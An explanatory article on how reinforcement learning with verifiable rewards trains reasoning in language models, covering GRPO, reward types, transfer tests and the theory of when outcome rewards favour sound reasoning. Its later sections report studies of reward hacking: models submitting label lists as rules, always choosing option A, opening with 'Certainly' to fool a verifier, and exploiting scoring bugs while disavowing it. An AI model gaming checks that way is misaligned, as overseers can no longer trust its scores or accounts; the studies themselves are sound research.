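# Reward design for reasoning in language models: transferable understanding or test performance

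## How are language models rewarded for reasoning, and what would count as understanding?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Since about 2024, developers have added a further stage of training for mathematics, programming and other subjects where a computer can check the answer. In this stage the model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, and then gives a final answer. A verifier, a program or model that checks the response, issues a reward, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. Learning from rewards is called reinforcement learning. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a known correct one, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

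Starting with STaR, the "self-taught reasoner", in 2022, researchers had models write solutions and learn from the ones that reached the right answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. OpenAI had released o1 two months earlier without publishing its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published both a training method and the finished model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the rest of the industry soon adopted the approach.

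Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a base model, one that had not yet been trained to reason through reinforcement learning. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers disagree about whether a model that improves like this has learned methods that carry over to new problems or something narrower that happens to earn the reward.

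### The training loop

In a simple example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model lists the eight primes, adds them up and writes 77 in a box. A short script extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the stored one, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the model's program on unit tests, which are inputs with known outputs, and commonly gives a reward of 1 only if the program passes every test.

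One round of training goes like this:

1. The training program picks a problem.
2. The model writes several responses to it. Sampling is partly random, so the chains of thought differ, and often the answers do too.
3. The verifier scores each response.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

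The cycle then repeats with other problems, and eventually with the same ones again. DeepSeek's run lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and 16 responses per question.

The fourth step needs a rule for how hard to push each response up or down. A common choice is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model ought to be doing. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others in its group. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe these two algorithms as the ones that dominate current practice. In GRPO the size of the push is the response's advantage:

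advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. A correct response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses are correct. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65; if seven are, each gets only about +0.38.

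When all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator so that the advantage is zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and at least one incorrect response. Either way, a model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, which is one reason the choice of training problems matters.

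The full algorithm also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a response's probability. Its original form penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself, but *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* omit this penalty to encourage exploration.

### Outcome, format and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A format reward depends on layout, such as whether the chain of thought sits between the required tags. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes outcome and process rewards by timing. An outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, while a process reward is given at the end of each step.

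A problem from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, makes the difference concrete. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Imagine three responses, all correctly laid out:

- Response A calls the numerator x, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, reaches 5x = 6x − 14 and concludes that x = 14.
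- Response B multiplies the 2 from 2/5 by the 7 in the problem and answers 14.
- Response C follows A as far as 5x = 6x − 14, then loses a sign and answers −14.

| Response | Outcome reward | Format reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound algebra, 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 for every step |
| B: 2 × 7, 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 for the multiplication |
| C: sound algebra with a slip, −14 | 0 | 1 | 1 for every step but the last, which gets 0 |

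B's method gives the right answer only because the correct solution is 2 × 7 divided by (3 × 2 − 5), and that divisor happens to be 1. If the denominator is instead 8 less than 3 times the numerator and the fraction equals 3/7, the right answer is 12, but B's method gives 24.

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, on an outcome reward and a format reward, weighted equally. *Reasoning Curriculum* dropped the format reward on the grounds that it can hinder exploration. Process rewards need someone or something to judge each step, and Lightman and colleagues paid for human labels. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned judge because its researchers had seen models exploit the judge's mistakes during long training runs. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a gap between what the verifier checks and what the designer wanted.

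### The worry about answer-only rewards

Under an outcome reward, A and B score the same, so GRPO gives them the same advantage and applies it to every token in each response. This reinforces B's multiplication much as it does A's algebra. If anything, it reinforces each of B's tokens slightly more, because the original formula divides by response length and B's response is shorter. GRPO makes C's response less likely, even though almost everything in it is right.

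The central objection to answer-only rewards is that nothing in the update refers to how the model reached its answer. In its strong form, this objection doesn't depend on any model behaving badly. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states formally that under outcome supervision the learner observes every step of a solution but gets no label for whether any step was correct. The reward therefore cannot separate a sound method from a coincidence, or from an answer remembered from pre-training text, as long as all of them give the right answers on the training problems. Which one the model ends up with depends on what it was already likely to write and how often that succeeded. A higher benchmark score doesn't show which one it learned, because most benchmarks also grade only the answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022)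 point out that bad reasoning is easy to filter out when it leads to a wrong answer, but much harder to catch when it leads to a right one.

DeepSeek's researchers deliberately chose a reward that ignored the method. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model, and a reward that depends only on answers leaves it free to find better ones. B's trick, moreover, gets no reward on the 3/7 problem. A trick that works by coincidence must keep producing right answers throughout the training set to keep being rewarded, and a large, varied set will rule out a great many such tricks. Finding out how many requires experiments and a definition of understanding that a model can be shown to fail.

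### Tests for transferable understanding

Experiments need a behavioural definition of transferable understanding, which here means a learned ability that still works when a problem's surface features, difficulty, combination of skills or subject changes. A model that relies on a shortcut, earning the reward without solving the task as intended, should fail under at least some of these changes. The tests below do not show whether a model understands anything in a deeper sense.

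The weakest test uses unseen problems of the same kind. It is still necessary because, as Lambert notes, RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, and a good score on those might come purely from memory. Passing shows that the model has learned more than a list of answers. But if the test problems all come from the same template as the training problems, a trick like B's may work on all of them. The test problems or their answers may also have been in the model's training data, which is known as contamination. Lightman and colleagues guarded against this by using school and competition exams that came out after they had compiled their pre-training data.

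The remaining changes are out-of-distribution, meaning that the test problems differ from the training problems in some specified way. One such change is to make the problems harder. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 problem generators, each with its own measure of complexity. They train a model on problems below a complexity cutoff and test it on problems above it. For example, a model trained to count the rectangles inside an octagon is tested on a twelve-sided figure. A model that passes probably has something close to the general procedure. Failure doesn't show that a model lacks understanding, because Sun and colleagues found that low accuracy on complex problems can come from models avoiding tedious calculation, even when the arithmetic they do carry out is correct.

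New combinations of skills are a more demanding test. Sun and colleagues train a model separately to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, then ask it for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Because the model has been trained on each skill, failure suggests that it has trouble combining them. Success is harder to interpret, because the combination may have appeared in its pre-training text, which contains plenty of algebra. They also test for new strategies, using problems where the practised method (listing cases) becomes unwieldy and a different one (counting everything, then subtracting the excess) works well.

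Restating a problem in a logically equivalent form can show whether an answer relies on surface details such as names. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) give a model descriptions of trains and ask for a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car, while a bad one just lists each train's direction (train0 east, train1 west). An ordinary verifier accepts both because it checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly. Helff and colleagues then rename the trains, keep their colours and other attributes the same, and check the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. For that one answer, the test shows about as clearly as any in this field whether it relies on names, but it detects nothing else. A rule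 that spelled out the full description of each eastbound train would pass and could still be useless on a new train.

The broadest test of transfer is performance in other subjects. *DeepSeekMath* used reinforcement learning only on questions related to GSM8K and MATH, two English-language sets of mathematics problems, and treated every other benchmark as out-of-domain. Scores rose on all of them, including the Chinese ones. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR raised the smaller model's score on GSM8K, one of the tests it targeted, from 84.3 to 87.6, but the average over the whole suite rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Even a real gain in a distant subject such as chemistry doesn't show what improved. The model may have learned a method of reasoning, or a general habit such as checking its work, which is useful but different from understanding chemistry. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model can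 fail a chemistry exam through lack of chemistry knowledge rather than poor reasoning.

The last test is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Researchers can cut a chain of thought short or plant an error in it, then see whether the final answer changes. If it never does, the text didn't produce the answer, although the model may have computed it soundly in some way that the text doesn't show. Uesato and colleagues use a related measure, the trace error rate, which is the share of correctly answered problems where human readers find at least one wrong step. It measures whether the written steps are correct, but a model could write correct steps without using them.

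### Pass@k and self-consistency

A model may solve a problem on one try and fail on another, so most results depend on how many tries the experimenter allows. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single try.

To estimate pass@k for one problem, experimenters generate n responses, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is then

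pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses drawn from the n are all wrong. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 responses pass. Pass@1 is 0.25, and by the formula pass@10 is about 0.948. It is tempting to skip the formula and compute 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10, which gives 0.944. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this simpler estimate comes out consistently too low.

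Self-consistency, or majority voting, also uses many responses. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), the method samples a range of chains of thought from the model and returns the most common answer. It needs no extra training or answer key. The right answer only has to appear more often than each wrong one, even if most responses are wrong. For example, if three of eight responses give 14 and the other five each give a different answer, the vote returns 14. On the AIME, voting over 16 responses raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

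Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k attempts is correct, however rare correct answers are. It therefore gives some indication of what the model is able to solve, and researchers use it to compare trained models with their base models. Under voting, a model succeeds only if it reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Both measures share the weakness of the answer check they rely on, and at large k a model can also score well on pass@k by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing scores 25% at pass@1 and 99% at pass@16.

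## Why would rewarding only the final answer teach sound reasoning?

Rewarding only the final answer may teach sound reasoning, even though an answer check cannot tell a sound solution from a lucky one when both end in the right number. If sound chains of thought reach the right answer more often than flawed ones, they earn more reward on average over thousands of responses, so training makes them more common. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a theorem about GRPO. The theorem is the best theoretical case for outcome rewards, and the same algebra shows when they backfire.

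### The theorem

Take one training problem and sort the model's responses into those with a correct chain of thought, meaning one that is logically accurate and complete, and those with a flawed one. Three numbers matter:

- p is the share of responses with a correct chain.
- α is the chance that a response with a correct chain gives the right answer.
- β is the chance that a response with a flawed chain gives the right answer.

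The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, so correct chains earn α on average and flawed ones earn β. The average over all responses is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

In a large group, the mean that GRPO subtracts settles close to μ, and the standard deviation it divides by settles close to σ = √(μ(1 − μ)), because every reward is either 0 or 1. A correct chain therefore has an average advantage of (α − μ)/σ, and a flawed one (β − μ)/σ. Substituting the expression for μ gives

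average advantage of a correct chain = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

average advantage of a flawed chain = −p(α − β)/σ

As long as the model produces both correct and flawed chains, p, 1 − p and σ are all positive, so the signs depend only on α − β. If α is larger, GRPO makes correct chains more likely and flawed ones less likely, and Wen and colleagues conclude that p keeps rising. If β is larger, the signs swap. If they are equal, GRPO pushes in neither direction.

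Suppose that 30% of the chains are correct and that 90% of those lead to the right answer. The other 10% go wrong at the end, perhaps by miscopying the result. Flawed chains reach the right answer by luck 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, and the average advantage is about +1.00 for correct chains and −0.43 for flawed ones. Training still favors sound reasoning on average, even though it pushes many individual responses in the wrong direction, since a fifth of the flawed chains earn the full reward and a tenth of the correct ones earn nothing.

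Now suppose every flawed chain uses a shortcut that always passes, so β is 1 while p and α stay the same.

| | Flawed chains sometimes get lucky (β = 0.2) | A shortcut always passes (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, μ | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.492 | 0.171 |
| Average advantage of correct chains | +1.00 | −0.41 |
| Average advantage of flawed chains | −0.43 | +0.18 |

Training now suppresses sound reasoning because the trick is slightly more reliable. The training scores would not reveal this, because the share of right answers rises in both cases. It climbs from 41% towards 90% in the first case, as sound reasoning takes over, and from 97% towards 100% in the second, as sound reasoning disappears. At least one real training set has contained a shortcut that always passed.

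### When does α exceed β?

Wen and colleagues assume that α exceeds β, an assumption they call logical coherence. They reason that pre-training on a vast body of text gives a model strong logical habits, so a correct chain tends to end in a correct answer. This is a good reason to expect a high α, but a much weaker reason to expect a low β, which depends on how easily a wrong method can reach the right answer on the problems in question.

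In the fraction problem from the previous section, multiplying 2 by 7 always gives the right answer, so β for that method is 1. In the version with 3/7, β is 0. The chance of getting the right answer also depends on the form of the answer. A blind guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only about once in a thousand tries on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

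Changing only the verifier can change the sign of α − β. In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, the bare list of trains has a β of 1 under the ordinary verifier and 0 under the one that renames the trains. A verifier can also lower α by rejecting right answers, for instance when the reference answer is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5. Whether α exceeds β therefore depends on the model, the problems and the verifier, and a theorem that assumes α exceeds β can't establish that this is true of language models in general. Wen and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail. They write that a bias left over from pre-training may happen to produce right answers, and that training would then reinforce it. For such cases they suggest adding human feedback or having the model learn from solutions it did not write itself.

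Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached the same condition by starting from the verifier's errors. They show that the direction in which GRPO moves the model depends on the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. This is α − β with the correctness of the response in place of the correctness of the chain. To test this, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the verifier's verdicts. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first try. Training with accurate verdicts raised this to 20.8%. When the verifier accepted right and wrong programs equally often, the score rose only to 13.4%. When it accepted 60% of wrong programs and 50% of right ones, the score fell to 0.16%.

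The sign of α − β therefore seems to matter about as much as the theory predicts. The experiment also suggests that training can tolerate ordinary noise, since the model still improved when the verifier accepted every correct program and 70% of the incorrect ones. But random errors harm training less than a shortcut does, because they don't favor any particular kind of wrong program, while a shortcut is a kind of wrong response that passes every time.

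### Group size and the two classes

The theorem also assumes large groups, but the sign of its result holds in small ones. In a group of any size, a rewarded response never gets a negative advantage and an unrewarded one never gets a positive advantage, so if correct chains earn the reward more often, their average advantage is higher. Small groups do add noise. With eight responses and p = 0.3, about 6% of groups contain no correct chain, and any reward in those groups goes to a flawed chain that reached the right answer by luck. Small groups also slow learning when nearly every response earns the reward. In the shortcut example, all eight responses earn it in about 78% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

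Sorting chains into only two classes is a more serious simplification, because β then averages over very different kinds of flawed chain. In the first example, where β = 0.2, the flawed 70% of responses could be made up of a shortcut that always passes (10% of all responses) and ordinary mistakes that pass about 7% of the time (60%). The average β is still 0.2, so the theorem predicts that sound reasoning will gain, and it does, with an advantage of +1.00. But the shortcut gets +1.20, and only the ordinary mistakes lose, at −0.70. Once training has eliminated the ordinary mistakes, the only flawed chains left are shortcuts, so β is 1 and further training makes sound reasoning less likely, as in the second column of the table. A run may well end before the shortcut takes over, particularly if the shortcut was rare at the start, but a favourable average early in training doesn't guarantee that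 sound reasoning will keep gaining.

A problem can also have several sound methods. In the idealised model of Rad and colleagues, GRPO gradually concentrates on whichever correct method was most common at the start, even if the others work equally well. That does no harm on the training problems, but it could leave the language model with fewer methods to try on new problems.

The theorem applies to any trait that correlates with reward, because the algebra doesn't depend on what the two classes mean. Sound reasoning is one such trait when α exceeds β. Wen and colleagues replace "correct and flawed" with "long and short" to explain why DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses during training. Long chains were right more often on average, so training favoured length, which they suggest may be why reasoning models overthink simple problems. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of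 RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a more general formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more common.

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, had proposed a similar view without the formulas. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward is best understood as a signal that reinforces whichever computations led to it. If an agent gets a reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal.

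In a later edit, Turner limited the argument to the family of algorithms that includes PPO (GRPO also belongs to this family). In another, Turner conceded that reward does not always reinforce the computations that came before it, and claimed only that it makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. An update makes the words of a rewarded response more probable, but the network may do this through a different computation from the one that first produced them. So even when the rewarded chain is sound, the written steps could become more common without the model getting better at working them out.

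### Credit for narrowing the search

Wen and colleagues take α and β as given. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) suggest why some methods succeed more often than others. They treat reasoning as a search through candidate answers and measure progress in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates.

Suppose the task is to find the six-digit string that a known function turns into a given output. There are a million candidates, so finding the right one takes about 20 bits of information. A model that works out one digit from the function's rules eliminates nine-tenths of the candidates and gains about 3.3 bits, so six such steps identify the string. A model that guesses whole strings and tests them eliminates only one candidate at a time, and its first failed guess gains little more than a millionth of a bit. Because responses have a maximum length, the first method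 will usually finish and the second almost never will. In general, a search that needs D bits cannot finish in T steps unless the steps yield an average of at least D/T bits.

At any point in a response, the model has some chance of reaching a correct answer. When the only reward comes at the end, the right credit for a token is how much it changes that chance. If the chance is 40% before a token and 55% after it, the token's credit is +0.15. Over a whole response, these changes add up to the final reward minus the chance of success at the start, because the intermediate chances cancel.

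GRPO does not calculate any of this, which is why it penalised the sound algebra in Response C for a sign lost at the end. Pang and Wang prove that, with large groups, the expected update is the same as if each token had received its own proper credit, apart from a scaling factor of 1/σ for the whole problem. The opening steps of Response C are penalised in that response, but they are rewarded in all the responses that begin the same way and finish correctly. This answers much of the complaint that outcome rewards ignore individual steps, although the correction holds only on average and small groups make it noisy.

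The proof makes the fairly mild assumptions that the reward is 0 or 1 at the end of the response and that the full algorithm's limits on each update can be left out. The further claim, that strategies yielding more bits per step earn more credit, is looser, because the credit for a step depends on what the model would otherwise have done. For example, a model might derive its answer half the time, succeeding in 90% of those attempts, and guess the other half of the time, succeeding in 30%. Its overall chance of success is 60%. Starting a derivation raises that to 90%, for a credit of +0.3, and starting to guess lowers it to 30%, for a credit of −0.3. If the model already derived its answer every time, starting a derivation would earn no credit.

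The gap between two success rates is again what matters, as in the theorem of Wen and colleagues, and Pang and Wang explain where it might come from. Problems that need many bits of information, combined with a limited response length, favour methods that rule out many candidates at once. On an easy problem, guessing also finishes in time, so the pressure to derive the answer disappears.

Another weakness of Pang and Wang's measure is that it counts progress towards an answer the verifier accepts, which may not be progress in reasoning. Recalling a memorised answer or using a shortcut that always passes can raise the chance of success from almost nothing to almost 1 in a single step, so these strategies score as the most efficient of all. Pang and Wang largely avoid this problem in their own tasks because their verifier runs the function on each string the model submits, but many verifiers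 are easier to pass.

Harder problems usually need more bits, so a strategy that yields more bits per step is more likely to solve them, provided the model uses it there. Neither theory shows that it will. Both analyse credit on the training problems, but the updates change weights that the model uses for every problem, and the mathematics does not cover how those changes affect its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Wen and colleagues say their theorem does not guarantee generalisation, although they measured more sound reasoning on competition problems outside the training set. In Pang and Wang's experiment, a model that had learned to derive its answers on problems like those in training often went back to guessing when the problems got harder.

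## How can a model earn the reward without learning the task?

The theorem in the previous section implies that a shortcut that always passes will beat sound reasoning that sometimes makes mistakes. Such shortcuts come from three faults. The check can be wrong, accepting answers that fail its own standard. It can be incomplete, applying its standard correctly but leaving out something the designer wanted. Or the check can be correct and complete but the training problems unrepresentative, so that an irrelevant feature predicts the right answer every time. A more accurate verifier fixes only the first of these faults.

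### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

The train puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* are the clearest case of an incomplete check. They come from the benchmark in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025). A program generates a hidden rule, along with trains that satisfy or violate it. The model must then write its own rule in a logic programming language. Harder levels have more trains, more kinds of facts about each car and longer hidden rules.

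Suppose there are four trains. Train0 and train1 go east, and each has a red car. Train2 and train3 go west and have only blue and green cars. Here are three possible answers:

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | passes | passes |
| Train0 goes east; train1 goes east | passes | fails |
| A train goes east if it includes car0_1 or car1_1 | passes | fails |

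The ordinary verifier checks only directions, so it rewards all three equally. The last answer has the form of a rule but is effectively a list, because it names particular cars. Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, the renaming check described earlier, detects both lists because it renames the cars as well as the trains. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones.

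They gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. Some of the results:

| Model | Hardest tier: real rule found | Hardest tier: shortcuts (of 250) | All tiers: shortcuts (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
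| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest tier, GPT-5 nano found a real rule in 3% of the puzzles and GPT-5 in half of them. But a verifier that checked only directions would have scored nano higher, at about 77% compared with about 50% for GPT-5.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. They found no shortcuts in the models they classify as trained without it, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. However, they only presume which OpenAI models were trained with RLVR, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts. The two larger Olmo models make a better comparison. Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same training set-up but a longer run of RLVR, took 13. The difference is small, but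 it also suggests that RLVR encourages shortcuts.

Shortcuts become much more common as the puzzles get harder. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Shortcuts also become more common when a model uses more computation per answer, as the three rows for GPT-5 mini show. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation goes into finding exploits. It also goes into solving puzzles. GPT-5 mini properly solved 8% of the hardest puzzles at low effort and 44% at high effort, a larger gain than it made through shortcuts.

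To test whether the verifier causes the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. The first copy earned its reward, up to 10 points, from the ordinary check on directions. Its scores with the original and the new names rose together until about step 250. After that, the score with the original names kept rising while the score with the new names levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. The second copy earned its reward from the check with new names, and its gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the ordinary verifier led the model to learn the shortcut, though it comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle. The fix was simple, since the stricter verifier runs the same check on renamed trains.

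### Reward hacking or a failure of understanding?

Helff and colleagues call this reward hacking, "not a failure of understanding". The wording of the puzzles supports this view, since the instructions say that a train's direction depends on its composition and ask for the shortest correct rule. GPT-5 nano found real rules for 99% of the puzzles in the easiest tier, so it can evidently follow these instructions when the puzzle is easy enough. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes something similar in other tasks. Models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

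But "understanding" could mean knowing what the puzzle asks for or being able to work out the rule. Models take the shortcuts mostly on puzzles whose rule they can't work out. GPT-5 nano listed labels on 74% of the hardest puzzles and solved almost none of them, so models probably fail to solve the puzzle first, then hack the reward by submitting a list instead of admitting the failure. It is also less certain that small models know what the puzzle asks for. Helff and colleagues suggest that smaller models may represent the objective less well, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim.

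The researchers had no access to the GPT-5 models' reasoning, and renaming can't distinguish a deliberate fallback from a habit. They also read the disguised lists as a sign that training may reward concealment. But the lists may simply result from the instructions, which require a rule in a particular form using only the supplied vocabulary. A list of car names written as a rule meets that requirement, though it is useless for a fifth train, whatever the model knew.

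### When every reward is accurate

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, showed that a model can learn a shortcut even when the verifier never makes a mistake. They turned GSM8K mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and made two versions of the training set, one with the options shuffled and one with the correct answer always at A. Both versions had the same questions and correct answers, so every reward for a right answer was accurate. But in the second version, a model could earn the full reward either by doing the mathematics or by always choosing A.

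Mishra and colleagues trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO, then tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled options. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 67% after training on shuffled options. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and scored about 26%, roughly what random guessing would give. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 82% after the first kind of training and 31% after the second. The larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept doing the mathematics, but size alone didn't predict which models would learn to pick A instead.

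Many of the models could still do the problems. One question asks how much more one juice box costs than another. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly works out that the difference is $2, option D, and then answers A. Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling. They first counted how often the last number in the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong, which was on 19% of that model's test questions. When they used a language model to judge whether the reasoning as a whole supported the right answer, the figure was 66%. After training on shuffled options, the two figures were 0% and 6%.

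The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. Another 200 steps of training on shuffled options removed the habit in some models, but in two of three runs the Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions. With only 50 questions, the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

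The design probably made the shortcut unusually easy to learn. The correlation was perfect, which is rare in real datasets, and Mishra and colleagues note that weaker ones may have different effects. In the first stage of training, models also answered with a single letter and no working. A small model struggles to do multi-step arithmetic without writing it down, but it can always answer A, so the habit may have formed before the model had much chance to learn to reason instead. The remedy was to shuffle the options, since no improvement to the verifier would have helped.

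### Verifier errors and the factor J

Real verifiers make two kinds of mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that a verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of these errors and found that different types of verifiers tend to make different errors. Programs that compare a final answer with a stored one mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Unit tests mostly err by accepting incorrect programs, because they try too few cases. Language models acting as judges also tend to accept too many incorrect responses.

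Both rates affect how hard training pushes. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and an incorrect one earns the false positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J is α − β from the theorem, applied to correct and incorrect responses instead of correct and flawed chains. By the same algebra, the gap in average advantage between correct and incorrect responses is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore favours correct responses only when J is positive.

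Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.896. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, so its J was 0.502. If half of the responses are correct, the gap in advantage is 2.00 with a perfect verifier, 1.80 with the rule-based checker and 1.02 with the language-model verifier. Training with the language-model verifier therefore still favors right answers, but only about half as strongly as training with a perfect one.

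This calculation works well for random errors, which depend only on whether a response is correct. As long as J is positive, a language model can raise its expected reward only by being right more often. In the idealised model of Rad and colleagues, random errors therefore change the speed of learning but not the final result. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the rewards were flipped on 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that this kind of noise mainly affects how fast a model learns.

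The tolerance has limits, since a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, although its J of 0.4 was higher. J also doesn't distinguish false negatives from false positives, which did more harm in the programming experiment of Rad and colleagues. Accurate verdicts gave a score of 20.8% in that experiment, while a J of 0.3 gave 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is hard to say how far any of these findings extend to other models.

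### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A verifier error is systematic when it depends on some feature of the problem or the response, such as a particular word. If the verifier accepts wrong responses that have this feature, the model can learn to produce it. The false positive rate then rises during training and J falls, so measurements of the verifier taken before training can be misleading.

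Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, which let them add errors to the verifier on purpose and still track the model's true accuracy. They trained two base models for 500 steps with each kind of error and then measured how often a single response was correct:

| Verifier during training | Qwen3 1.7B | Olmo 3 7B |
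|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

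By about step 50, a verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward and learning stalled. The word "Certainly" had much the same effect. The models learned to open with it, and although the arithmetic that followed was mostly sound, improving it no longer earned them more reward.

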